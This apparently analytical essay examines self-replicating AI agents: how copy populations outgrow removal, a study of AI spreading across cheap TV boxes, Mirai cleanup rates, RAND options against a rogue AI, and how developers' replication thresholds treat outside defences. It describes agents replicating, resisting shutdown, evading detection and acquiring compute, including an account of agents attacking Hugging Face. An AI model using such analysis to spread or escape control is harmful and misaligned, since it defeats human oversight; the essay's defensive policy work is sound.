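
### How a larger population changes the odds

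More copies make more attempts. If one copy has a 1% chance of getting past a defence, the chance that at least one of 300 copies will get past it is 95%. Copies can also share what they learn. In tests at Anthropic, Zhou and Freeman had a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, pass notes about its successes and failures to the next generation. Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus* reports that Qwen's success rate at setting up a model on new hardware rose from 45% to between 61% and 84%.

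A growing population can also overwhelm the people who review suspicious cases. Suppose a provider's staff can remove up to 100 copies a day, and the population would double every three days if nobody interfered. Each copy makes about 0.23 new ones a day, so 433 copies make about 100. If the staff start before the population reaches 433, they can remove copies faster than new ones appear, but if they start later, they fall further behind each day. Automatic suspension avoids this limit, but it also causes mistakes like the one that cut off Railway.

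Copies in different countries are harder to remove because no single company or court has authority over all of them. One example is Mirai, malware that hijacks poorly secured routers, cameras and other household devices. *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (Çetin, Gañán et al., 2019) traced it to internet addresses in 232 countries and territories and on more than 21,000 separately run networks.

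They could do this because every infected device had the same quirk. When Mirai looked for new victims, it set a number that is normally random to the address it was contacting. The researchers monitored blocks of unused addresses, where no legitimate traffic should arrive, and used this quirk to recognise Mirai wherever it came from. This is correlated detection, in which finding one copy helps defenders find the others because they share traits.

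AI agents may share a cryptocurrency wallet, an account with an AI company or a place to exchange messages, as OpenAI's agents did before they attacked Hugging Face. If each copy that defenders find leads them to two more through such links, they remove three copies per investigation, and a copy's average life falls to a third. But Palisade's agents installed themselves differently from run to run, so agents may have less in common than copies of Mirai. They would share their weights, but if those are published, anyone can download them, so finding them on a machine is only weak evidence that it hosts one of the copies.

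Copies also compete for hardware. The prototype worm that Clark describes runs its model on the GPUs of the computers it infects, so it can't grow beyond the number of vulnerable machines with a suitable GPU. In a discussion of *Personality Self-Replicators*, one commenter predicts that as soon as an environment can support a few such agents, they will fill it to capacity. With defenders at work, they would stop short of that. If each copy picks its next target at random and fails when the target is already taken, the population levels off at:

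copies = suitable machines × (1 − r/c)

With 500 suitable servers and r/c at 63%, the population would level off at about 183 copies, so defenders who are too slow to wipe it out can still keep it small. If owners also repaired 40% of the servers, and copies kept wasting time on them, the copying rate would fall by 40%. Removal would then be slightly faster than copying, and the population would die out. Vaccination can similarly end an outbreak without reaching everyone.

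Finally, growth attracts attention. Kimwolf is a botnet made up mostly of hijacked Android television boxes. According to Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns*, it included more than 1.8 million devices in 2025 and briefly ranked above Google on a chart of top websites. A botnet of 20 devices would not have appeared on that chart. An agent could avoid such attention by staying small, but it would then have much less computing power.

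### Anthropic's television boxes

In October 2026, Zhou and Freeman published the most detailed study so far of whether an AI could spread through household devices instead of rented or stolen servers. They tested parts of the process separately, which makes the study easy to misread.

One experiment tested whether cheap devices could run a useful model. The researchers bought 15 off-brand Android television boxes for about $55 each and used them to run Gemma4-26B-A4B, a Google model with 26 billion parameters. The model was too big for a single box, so they put two of its layers on each one, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026). Together, the boxes produced 0.39 tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) a second, or fewer than 20 words a minute.

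In another experiment, mentioned earlier, Qwen3.5-9B set up a language model on eight of nine types of hardware. The hardware included Apple computers, a PC with a powerful graphics card and chips made for data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*. This is good evidence that a small model can adapt to new machines, but many of these were far more powerful than a television box.

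The test of the whole cycle used eight simulated Android devices in Google's cloud. The agent had to move from one device to the next, transfer the files, start a model there and repeat. GLM-5.2, made by the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight devices in four of five trials and seven in the other. No other open-weight model could complete the cycle unless GLM-5.2 coordinated it. The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that models stronger than GLM-5.2 could also complete it.

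GLM-5.2 installed a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on each device instead of copying itself. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters and takes up more than a terabyte, so it ran on a separate server. As Tom's Hardware points out, the study doesn't show that a small model can replicate independently across consumer hardware. Shutting down the separate server would have stopped the spread.

The devices also had a debugging connection that required no password, so the agent hardly had to break in. La Nouvelle Tribune reports that Zhou and Freeman therefore describe the result as an upper bound on real-world success. This simplification may be fairly realistic for the cheapest boxes. According to Centrum.cz, some ship with the same connection open, and Kimwolf exploited devices of this kind. Standard Android protects the connection in several ways, so the result probably applies more to badly made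 boxes than to household devices in general.

The researchers describe the remaining obstacle as a gap between a floor, the ability a model needs to replicate, and a ceiling, the ability of the best model that target devices can run. In October 2026, the ceiling was still below the floor. Based on past improvements on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, they projected that a model with up to 30 billion parameters could reach the floor by the end of the year.

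That projection covers general ability, and replication may require skills that the index measures poorly. A model of that size would also still run slowly and need many boxes. The gap could also close if agents infected better hardware, since some household computers are far more powerful than a $55 television box.

### Two million devices and forty processors

Zhou and Freeman used the speed of the boxes and the amount of text a model had to produce to estimate how long setting up a new copy would take. Tom's Hardware reports estimates of 28 to 51 hours for Qwen3.5-9B and 71 to 150 hours for Gemma. By comparison, a conventional worm can reach tens of thousands of vulnerable machines within minutes.

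The researchers then considered a fleet the size of Kimwolf, which had more than two million devices at its peak, according to other reports. With 15 devices to a copy, it could hold about 133,000 copies of Gemma. Together, they would produce at most about as much text as 40 H100s, a type of Nvidia GPU used in data centres. At the $2 per GPU-hour assumed earlier, an agent could rent 40 GPUs for $80 an hour.

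This comparison shows that the invented operational threshold of 100 processors running for 30 days is ambiguous. Two million hijacked devices would not cross it if "processor" means an H100, but 100 television boxes would if it means any processor. A useful threshold would have to specify the type of processor or the amount of work it can do.

Tom's Hardware also calculates that infecting two million devices, at 28 hours each, would take about 6,300 years of an agent's time. The copies would share this work, however, and growing from one copy to 133,000 takes only 17 doublings, or about seven weeks if each doubling takes three days. The calculation is more useful as a reminder of how long the devices would have to stay infected while the fleet grew.

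The fleet could still do harm despite its low output. Criminals use botnets to send spam and flood websites with traffic, which requires many internet connections but little computing power. Even so, the experiments fall far short of what Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned about in September 2026. According to the Korea Times, he said that within a year or less, AI might be able to hijack "the entire internet" with "a persistent botnet".

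Tom's Hardware argues that such a fleet would be very easy to detect, because moving large model files and running one model across several machines would generate so much traffic. That is probably right on a closely monitored company network. But few people check their home traffic, and a television box normally downloads several gigabytes whenever someone watches a film. An internet provider would be better placed to notice the boxes constantly exchanging data with each other.

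### How quickly people cleaned up Mirai

Çetin and colleagues measured how fast a European internet provider with several million customers could clean up infected household devices. When the provider learned that a customer had a Mirai infection, the researchers randomly assigned that customer to one of three groups. The provider quarantined 40 customers, emailed 40 others, and told the remaining 43 nothing for 14 days.

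Customers in quarantine could reach only 41 approved websites, including sites for online banking and antivirus software. If they tried to visit any other site, they saw a page explaining the infection and how to remove it. They could restore their connection by filling in a form about what they had done, but they lost this option after being quarantined twice more within 30 days.

If defenders remove infections at a constant rate, these results can be converted into the slowest growth that would still outpace them. The share still infected after 14 days is e^(−14r), and growth stops if the doubling time is longer than 0.69/r days. The last two columns are calculated in this way and do not appear in the study:

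| Group | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Average length of infection | Growth stops if doubling takes longer than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine, with improved instructions | 40 | 92% | 5.5 days | 3.8 days |
| Quarantine, with the company's usual instructions (earlier, not randomised) | 97 | 88% | 6.6 days | 4.6 days |
| Email only | 40 | 77% | 9.5 days | 6.6 days |
| No notification | 43 | 74% | 10.4 days | 7.2 days |
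| Business customers, no notification (not randomised) | 62 | 58% | 16.1 days | 11.2 days |

If setting up each new copy were the only thing that took time, the number of Qwen3.5-9B copies would double every 1.2 to 2.1 days and the number of Gemma copies every 3 to 6.3 days. Even quarantine would then be too slow to stop Qwen, but it would stop Gemma unless Gemma's copies doubled in less than 3.8 days. With no notification, both would increase in number. In practice, searching for devices, transferring files and recovering from failed attempts would slow the copying, perhaps enough for quarantine to work.

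These thresholds are rough. With only 40 customers in quarantine, the true clean-up rate could plausibly be from 80% to 98%, which would move the 3.8-day threshold to about 6 days at the low end and 2.5 days at the high end. Removal also slowed over time. Half of the quarantined infections were gone within 26 hours and 88% within five days, but 8% remained after two weeks. A few devices that stay infected for months could greatly raise the average infection time, and each would have more time to infect others.

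Quarantine may also work better against a spreading agent than the clean-up times suggest, because it immediately cuts an infected device off from most of the internet, even if the owner takes a week to fix it. The most important factor is therefore how soon the provider finds the device. But in the study, the list the company relied on showed, on a typical day, only about a tenth of the infected addresses that the researchers could see by monitoring unused addresses. The 92% applies only to infections the company knew about.

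Mirai was also easy to remove, because restarting or unplugging a device deletes it. This probably explains much of the clean-up among customers nobody had notified, where about 37% of infections disappeared within an hour. Software that survived a restart would last longer, although a model that used all of a television box's computing power might slow it so much that its owner unplugged it for good.

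A model split across many boxes is also vulnerable because losing any one box leaves its group incomplete. If a box stays infected for 5.5 days on average, a group of 15 loses one about every nine hours. Without any notification, it would still lose one about every 17 hours. A copy of Gemma needs at least 71 hours to set up another copy, so it would have to replace several of its own boxes before it finished. The estimate of 133,000 copies assumes that every group is complete, so a real fleet of the same size might have far fewer copies running.

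### Whether botnets come back

Cleaning a device does not necessarily fix the flaw that let the malware in. In Çetin and colleagues' laboratory, vulnerable devices caught Mirai again within minutes of being connected to the internet. Yet of the 97 customers in the earlier quarantine group, only five (5%) reappeared in the infection data over the next five months. The researchers could not fully explain the difference. Besides restarting their devices, customers may have, for example, changed passwords or disconnected the devices permanently.

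Shutting down the servers that control a botnet and cleaning the infected machines are complementary ways to fight it. In January 2021, police from eight countries seized the servers of Emotet, a botnet that criminals used to install other malware. In April, they used those servers to delete Emotet from infected computers. The seizure interrupted Emotet for about ten months, but it did not stop everyone who knew how to run it, and by November criminals had begun to rebuild it.

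Police could not do the same to an AI that ran independently on each device. According to The Korea Times, Anthropic's study says that such an AI would be hard to shut down "since there's no centralized point to shut off". If a few copies survived a clean-up, they could start again without human operators, so incomplete removal is more dangerous than it is for an ordinary botnet. But this argument would not apply to GLM-5.2 as tested, because it controlled the whole process from one server.

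Without central servers to seize, defenders would depend more on quarantine and on fixing devices before agents reached them. *Anthropic предупреждает* (2026), a Russian report on the study, mentions a ban on default passwords, which is already law in the UK. It adds that the researchers expect AI botnets to adapt to such measures. Zhou and Freeman recommend making devices harder to infect, but according to Cybernews they also want people to prepare for a world where replicators "are here to stay".

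Çetin and colleagues warn that quarantine will be hard to expand because internet providers have little incentive to use it. A provider pays for the system and for handling calls from annoyed customers, while much of the benefit goes to people on other networks whom the infected devices would have attacked.

### Options for a worldwide response

If quarantine and takedowns failed, governments might consider much more drastic measures. Vermeer (2025) examined three in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper from the research organisation RAND. He assumed that an AI had spread, or was about to spread, around the world and posed an imminent, catastrophic threat. He considered only measures that the United States could conceivably take alone and at short notice.

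The most destructive option is to detonate nuclear weapons high above the ground so that their electromagnetic pulses damage electronics. Vermeer estimates that covering the continental United States with a strong pulse would take 50 to 100 detonations, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Buildings would protect many computers, particularly in data centres, but the pulses could badly damage the power grid. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the detonations for an attack and retaliate. He concludes that this may not be a viable option.

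Another possible defence is to shut down the internet to slow copying and prevent copies from coordinating. The most practical way might be to disable the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run its central servers, and nine of them are based in the United States. But other computers store the information, so most look-ups would probably keep working for about a day, and Vermeer doubts that losing the system would stop a capable AI. Physically disconnecting the internet would involve more than 1,000 exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables.

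Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI. People would still have to find and remove the copies, and organise this without the internet. Meanwhile, hospitals, banks and other essential services would lose systems they rely on.

The remaining option is to use other AI systems. Vermeer describes "digital vermin" that would spread rapidly and use up computing power the rogue AI needs, and "hunter/killer AI" that would find and delete its copies. In the growth model, digital vermin would reduce the number of available machines, while hunter/killer AI would raise the removal rate. Hunter/killer AI could also run in well-equipped data centres, while the rogue AI would have to use whatever hardware it could find. Vermeer thinks these tools are more likely to work than the other two options, but they remain speculative, and an AI strong enough to defeat the rogue AI might itself be hard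 to control.

Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to work reliably once an AI has spread worldwide, so preventing such a crisis is essential. He also recommends planning with other countries in advance, because coordinated local and national responses could be more effective and do less damage.

His pessimism does not extend to every group of copies. He deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre or isolating part of a network, and writes that these would probably be better where defenders can identify specific targets. A few hundred copies on known servers would be one such case.

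Identifying the target may be the hardest part, as it was when Hugging Face did not know whose agents had attacked it. In October 2025, RAND ran an exercise in which participants played senior US security officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. *Infinite Potential*, RAND's report on the exercise, lists working out who was responsible as a key need, because the answer would shape how other countries responded.

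Governments can also try to keep agents from getting the model weights they need to replicate. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, recommend stronger security for model weights. That could stop the most capable private models from spreading, but it wouldn't affect models such as GLM-5.2, whose weights anyone can already download.

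## Whether risk thresholds should count outside defences

Anyone who writes a risk threshold for replication must decide whether to count the defences of banks, cloud providers and investigators. An agent that replicates easily in a sandbox may still fall below a threshold that counts them, but it would cross one that doesn't.

### What developers' policies count

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, has no replication threshold. Two of its four thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons. The others cover AI systems that could sabotage the organisations relying on them and AI that can automate research. Anthropic judges each threat by the risk that remains after its own mitigations. It also reports any other considerations that matter to the analysis. These could include outside defences, but the policy doesn't require Anthropic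 to consider them.

One of the weapons thresholds nevertheless depends on an obstacle in the outside world. It applies to models that could replace the human experts whose shortage is now the main barrier to developing novel chemical and biological weapons. If such experts were easy to hire, a model that replaced them would add much less risk.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) makes autonomous replication a "Research Category", which means OpenAI studies it but has set no threshold that triggers safeguards. A capability can become a "Tracked Category" only if it creates a risk that is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Outside defences could affect the last condition, because harm from replication might be possible to remedy if providers could reliably remove rogue agents. OpenAI doesn't make that argument and says only that its threat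 models for replication are not yet mature enough.

OpenAI's definition of the category is also demanding. The agent must survive, replicate, resist shutdown, acquire resources and commit crimes that together cause severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An agent that kept 1,000 processors running but harmed nobody would therefore not qualify.

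OpenAI's thresholds for hacking take defences into account. A model reaches the "High" level if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", so success against an unprotected server would not be enough. OpenAI also considered outside barriers when it moved nuclear weapons to the research list, citing the difficulty of getting fissile material and specialised equipment and the secrecy of the necessary expertise.

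The clearest threshold for resource acquisition that takes outside defences into account is in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. Its highest tier for loss of control gives the example of a model that "can acquire resources and expand capacity against active countermeasures". An agent that could expand only while nobody opposed it would not fit that example. But OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory, and it does not specify how many resources the model would have to acquire, for how long, or against what countermeasures.

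The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* describes a misalignment level at which a model's reasoning could undermine human control "assuming no additional mitigations were applied". The company called the level exploratory and did not use it to decide which risks were acceptable. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent review, the April 2026 update merged the misalignment section with the one on AI research. The merged section has levels for stealth and for machine-learning research, but none for replication.

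Outside defences can also influence which safeguards a developer chooses after it has applied a threshold. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it trains its frontier models without live internet access, partly because of the state of internet security. In this case, weak outside defences are a reason for stricter safeguards. None of these policies lets a developer relax its safeguards because a bank or cloud provider would probably stop a replicating agent.

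### How Anthropic's replication threshold disappeared

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, included a replication threshold. It applied to a model that showed "early signs of autonomous self-replication ability", as quoted in the forum discussion *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*. Crossing the threshold would have required the company to adopt ASL-3, a stricter set of protections against theft and misuse. Anthropic also promised to pause if it couldn't put the required protections in place in time, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains.

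In October 2024, Anthropic replaced the threshold with a checkpoint. If a model reached it, Anthropic would test the model more thoroughly and speed up work on stronger safeguards, but ASL-3 would no longer apply automatically. A critic quoted in *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, another forum discussion, called this a downgrade and complained that Anthropic had not explained it.

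The complaint is only partly right. In its changelog, Anthropic says that it originally wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, but that it no longer believed these abilities, at the levels it first considered, required ASL-3. It doesn't say what changed its mind or mention banks, providers or any other outside defence, so the change isn't evidence that Anthropic had started to count them.

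Anthropic has since removed the checkpoint too, probably in the February 2026 rewrite. It isn't in the threshold table of version 3.4, and its removal isn't listed in the changelog entries for the four versions after the rewrite. The claim that Anthropic dropped its replication threshold is therefore accurate, but it combines two decisions made 16 months apart.

The remaining thresholds are also less binding on Anthropic than the original ones were. The company now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following those recommendations unilaterally. Counting outside defences might matter less now, since crossing a threshold no longer automatically triggers a fixed set of safeguards. It would still affect the argument Anthropic has to make in its risk reports.

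### What the Seoul commitments and the EU code allow

Governments have largely left this question to developers. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. The commitments let companies base their thresholds on capabilities, risk estimates, safeguards, the setting in which people use a model, or other relevant factors. A company could therefore use either a sandbox score or an estimate that includes providers' fraud teams.

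The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, is a little more restrictive. Companies that sign it must define risk tiers by what a model can do, and may add risk estimates and other suitable measures. They must also leave a safety margin for uncertainty, including the chance that their tests missed some of a model's abilities. A risk estimate that counts outside defences could therefore supplement a capability threshold but would be hard to use as a replacement.

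In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is also its public summary under the code, OpenAI defines tiers mainly by capability, considers the risk that remains after safeguards, and then adds a margin. It has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold without direct evidence, because it couldn't rule out that the model had done so.

### Whether replication is a threat or a low bar

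Whether a replication threshold should count outside defences also depends on the threshold's purpose. In *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, Segerie (2024) argued that replication was getting too little attention as a threat in its own right. He did not necessarily expect disaster from the first agents able to replicate, but he worried about the next generation. He wanted a treaty to stop such models from spreading before that point.

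One commenter on Segerie's post was much more concerned about the millions of models that people would deliberately deploy, some of them on highly sensitive work, than about replicating agents, which would constantly have to fight off attempts to shut them down. Commenters on this side of the discussion also treated replication as a low bar, because most people could do the sort of tasks involved in buying computing power, while more plausible catastrophes would require expert hacking. They thought a model that couldn't replicate probably couldn't do the more dangerous things either.

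Another commenter agreed that replication was not a very convincing threat by itself, but thought it could become one during a crisis. If developers slowed down because their models seemed dangerous, agents that were already running independently might keep improving themselves. The commenter guessed that powerful AIs running independently could make a serious attempt at a slowdown 20% less likely to succeed. The reply was that such agents would have far less computing power than the laboratories, and that governments able to organise a slowdown could also restrict the agents.

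These views lead to different thresholds. If replication is the threat, a bank that refuses an agent's payment helps prevent the harm, so the threshold should account for that refusal. If a replication test is a stand-in for other abilities, such as sabotaging a developer from the inside, the bank's refusal does nothing to reduce the danger, and counting it would make the test a worse guide to those abilities.

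Anthropic's and OpenAI's current policies fit the low-bar view better, because both have thresholds for automating AI research and neither has one for replication. But a low bar can reassure a developer only while models fail to clear it. In Palisade's undefended test, Opus 4.6 produced a working copy in 81% of runs where it did not refuse. Developers of similarly capable models can no longer point to failure on such a task, so they would need a harder capability test or an estimate of what the defences would do.

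### Reasons to leave defences out

If defences make the real world harder than the sandbox, a developer that ignores them gains a safety margin. It may need that margin because testers can miss some of a model's abilities. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what people may later get a model to do. The size of the margin is unknown, however, and a developer that has already used it to excuse imperfect testing can't also use it to justify weaker safeguards.

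A threshold that ignores outside defences also gives earlier warning. Suppose the number of processors an agent could keep running doubles every four months as models improve, and defences cut that number to an eighth. The estimate without defences would reach 1,000 processors three doublings, or one year, before the estimate with them. A developer that needed six months to prepare safeguards would have enough time.

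The developer could get the same warning by counting defences and setting the threshold at 125 processors. But this would work only while defences cut the fleet to an eighth of its size. If agents became better at keeping their accounts open, so that defences only halved the fleet, an agent estimated to hold 125 processors would hold 500.

A similar worry came up when OpenAI removed persuasion from its *Preparedness Framework*, partly because it thought many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critical response, accepts this for milder risks but argues that society could not hope to deal with the most extreme level of persuasion in OpenAI's earlier framework. Similarly, for replication, a fraud team that stops today's agents should count for something when assessing those agents, but for much less when assessing a model that is better at deception.

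Providers also haven't promised AI developers anything, so a cloud company could drop an identity check to win customers without telling the laboratory whose risk estimate depended on it. A defence that somebody has a legal duty to maintain deserves more credit than a voluntary one. OpenAI already relies on other people's barriers when it gives nuclear weapons a lower priority, but governments enforce controls on fissile material by law, while the US proposal to require identity checks at cloud providers appears never to have become final.

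Commenters on Segerie's post also disagreed about how far sales of computing power could be restricted. One commenter thought that crime would be hard to stop, but that it would be relatively easy to prevent agents from paying for computing, and that larger operations would be easier to detect. Others doubted this because many GPUs around the world were untracked and some countries would enforce weaker rules. One of them had recently rented three servers, each with eight powerful GPUs, without any identity check.

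The two sides were closer than they first appeared. The commenter who most strongly doubted that anyone could shut down every rogue agent still thought the world could shut such agents out of most of the GPU supply, and did not claim they could get even 5% of it. The three rented servers had 24 GPUs in total, enough for a small operation but only 2.4% of a threshold of 1,000 processors. Defences may therefore deserve little credit against a threshold of 20 processors and much more against one of 100,000. The exchange doesn't settle how much credit they deserve at 1,000.

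Model size also affects this. A commenter estimated that one copy of a large future model might need 8 to 12 such servers, or 64 to 96 GPUs. At that size, an operation with 1,000 GPUs could run only 10 to 15 copies, and even one copy would need more hardware than the three servers one commenter had rented. An agent built on a small model would not have this problem.

Finally, an undefended test is easier to repeat than one that depends on a provider's secret fraud rules. But Anthropic already gave up some repeatability in 2024, when it replaced its predefined tests with a broader argument that a model was far enough from each threshold. It did so because fixed tests might miss new risks or be too strict. Counting defences would add judgement to a process that the review of Google DeepMind's framework already criticises for relying on internal judgement. A developer could reduce this problem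 by publishing its inputs, so that others could replace any they disagreed with and redo the calculation.

### Reasons to count them

The main reason to count outside defences is that people want thresholds to prevent harm. Two models might have the same sandbox score, but outside the sandbox one might leave obvious traces and lose every account within a day, while the other avoids notice for months. A threshold that ignores defences would treat them alike, which can hide an important difference in the models' own abilities.

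Stronger safeguards also have drawbacks. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the monitoring OpenAI introduced in August 2026 adds about 20% in computing overhead. Amelia Glaese, an OpenAI vice president, said the extra measures for Astra may "sometimes slow, pause, or stop legitimate work" (Business Standard, *OpenAI says upcoming Astra model requires stronger safety guardrails*). OpenAI adopted these measures for reasons other than replication, but a replication threshold could require similar ones.

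An invented example shows when the cost matters. Suppose a 20% overhead costs a developer $200 million a year, and the safeguards would prevent 80% of an expected $10 billion loss if an agent got loose. They would pay for themselves if the yearly chance of that loss was above:

break-even chance = $200 million / (0.8 × $10 billion) = 2.5%

If the estimated chance is 20% without outside defences and 2% with them, counting them changes the decision. If the loss would be $100 billion, however, the break-even chance falls to 0.25%, and the safeguards are worthwhile on either estimate. Counting defences therefore matters only when the break-even chance lies between the two estimates, so for the largest possible losses a developer may not need to settle whether to count them.

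The calculation leaves out who bears the loss. The developer pays for the safeguards, but most of the damage may fall on other people, so the developer has a reason to prefer the 2% figure. This is a good argument for having outsiders review the estimate, but it doesn't make the 20% figure more accurate.

If a developer announces that a model has crossed a replication threshold and nothing visible happens, people may take the next announcement less seriously, even though the threshold may have prevented harm by leading to better safeguards. A threshold that is too low can also lose credibility when the developer changes it. Anthropic decided after a year that its first replication threshold didn't justify ASL-3, and the critic quoted earlier saw the change as a weakening of the policy.

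Estimating what the defences do would also show which ones to improve. If how long accounts last turned out to matter most, a developer could help providers find abusive accounts sooner. OpenAI already lists help with cyberdefence among its responses to the "High" hacking threshold, and Anthropic plans to share information about the most worrying weapons threats with policymakers. A developer could do this work without using the results to relax its own safeguards, so the benefit is a reason to make the estimate but only a weak reason to include it in the threshold.

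### A tripwire followed by a defended estimate

A developer could combine the approaches by setting a threshold for capability measured without defences. If a model crossed it, the developer would have to estimate the risk with defences included, and apply stricter safeguards until that estimate was complete. Crossing the threshold would not by itself prove that the model was too dangerous.

Anthropic's 2024 checkpoint was similar, since reaching it would have led to more testing and faster preparation, but it did not guarantee stronger safeguards. A tripwire would be more useful with a deadline and a default outcome. For example, the developer might have 60 days to produce the estimate, after which the temporary safeguards would become permanent unless outside reviewers accepted it.

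OpenAI followed roughly this sequence for hacking in 2026. On 7 August, it said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), it kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold while it strengthened safeguards. After more tests, it confirmed the designation on 1 September in *Path to Astra*. The process took 25 days, so a precautionary threshold doesn't have to stop work indefinitely. But the second step, like the first, assessed the model's ability, which is easier for a developer to test than the behaviour of banks and cloud providers.

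If a tripwire is so sensitive that every new model trips it, staff may start to treat the estimate as a formality. Anthropic suggests a partial remedy in its threshold for automated research, saying it may make sense to add earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds that lead to less demanding safeguards. A replication tripwire could similarly start with simple measures, such as closer monitoring, and leave more demanding ones until after the estimate.

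### Credit for measured defences

Another compromise is to count only defences that somebody has measured and agreed to maintain. A developer would need recent results from testing the defence against AI agents. A named organisation would have to report if the defence weakened, and credit for the defence would expire after, say, six months. The developer would use the cautious end of the measured range instead of the best guess.

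Existing policies let one outside factor, the actions of other developers, affect safeguards under special conditions. If another company releases a dangerous model with weaker safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, but only if it has rigorously confirmed this, judges that the change won't meaningfully increase overall risk, acknowledges the change publicly, and stays more protective than the other company. When a similar argument about other developers plays a major role in one of Anthropic's decisions, its chief executive, its board and an oversight trust must all approve the risk report. A developer that wants to count a provider's fraud team as a defence could face comparable conditions.

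If a provider refused to take part, the developer would get no credit for that provider's defences. This is cautious, but it may overstate the risk if the defences are good. Refusal would at least give the developer a reason to pay for the tests, since without them it would have to bear the full cost of its safeguards.

### Publishing two figures

A developer could also publish one estimate with defences and one without, so that readers could see how much of the developer's confidence depended on outside companies. If an agent could run 4,000 processors without defences and 400 with them, the defences would be reducing the number by a factor of ten. If the figures in the next report were 8,000 and 2,000, the factor would have fallen to four, and readers would know that the agent had improved and the defences had become less effective. A single estimate with defences would show only the rise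 from 400 to 2,000.

The risk reports that Anthropic publishes every three to six months would be a natural place for the two figures. The figures could mislead, though, if a developer quoted the lower one to regulators and the higher one to customers who wanted a capable agent. Publishing both would also show the disagreement without settling it, so the developer would have to say in advance which figure determined its safeguards.

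A developer could publish totals and give the details only to reviewers and the providers concerned, so that the public figures don't reveal which providers have weak checks.

### Running 1,000 processors for a month

A risk threshold might be 1,000 H100-class processors that an agent keeps running for 30 days against its developer's will. At the $2 per processor-hour assumed earlier, they would cost $1.44 million. The example agent from the section on risk estimates added 80 processors a day, but account closures limited it to about 400, with roughly a 10% chance that the true figure was above 1,000.

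If no provider closed any accounts, the fleet would pass 1,000 on the 13th day, provided that the agent could pay. The options would then work as follows:

| Option | Result for this agent | What the developer would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Leave defences out | Crosses the threshold | Run the sandbox test and apply the stronger safeguards |
| Count all defences at their best guess | Stays below it, at 400 | Estimate account life and update the estimate when providers change their checks |
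| Tripwire | Trips it, and the 10% chance goes to reviewers | Apply temporary safeguards, produce the estimate by a deadline and pay for outside review |
| Credit for measured defences | Crosses it, because nobody has measured account life for AI agents | Apply the stronger safeguards, or arrange tests with providers and repeat them |
| Two figures | More than 1,000 without defences; about 400 with them | Publish both with their ranges and say in advance which one decides |

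Using the best estimate of how well defences work gives the most lenient result, but it ignores the 10% chance that the agent would exceed the threshold. A developer that counts defences therefore has to state what chance of exceeding the threshold it accepts. If it accepts no more than 5%, this agent fails even with every defence included.

Measuring how long accounts last could change the result. If tests with providers showed that the average account life was between three and eight days, the fleet would level off at no more than 640, and the developer could justify some credit. But the tests would cover only the providers that agreed to them. If half the agent's accounts were with other sellers that never closed any, the fleet would still pass 1,000 on about day 18, unless those sellers ran out of processors first. The developer would therefore need to know how many processors the untested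 sellers had, which may be harder to find out than how well the tested providers performed.

For a model with private weights, the tripwire seems the best choice at present. The developer can act on it without waiting for the missing measurements, and it gives the developer a reason to collect them. The developer can also tighten its own safeguards again if the outside defences weaken, as long as it still controls the weights. A developer that publishes the weights gives up that option, so it should use the undefended figure when deciding whether to publish.
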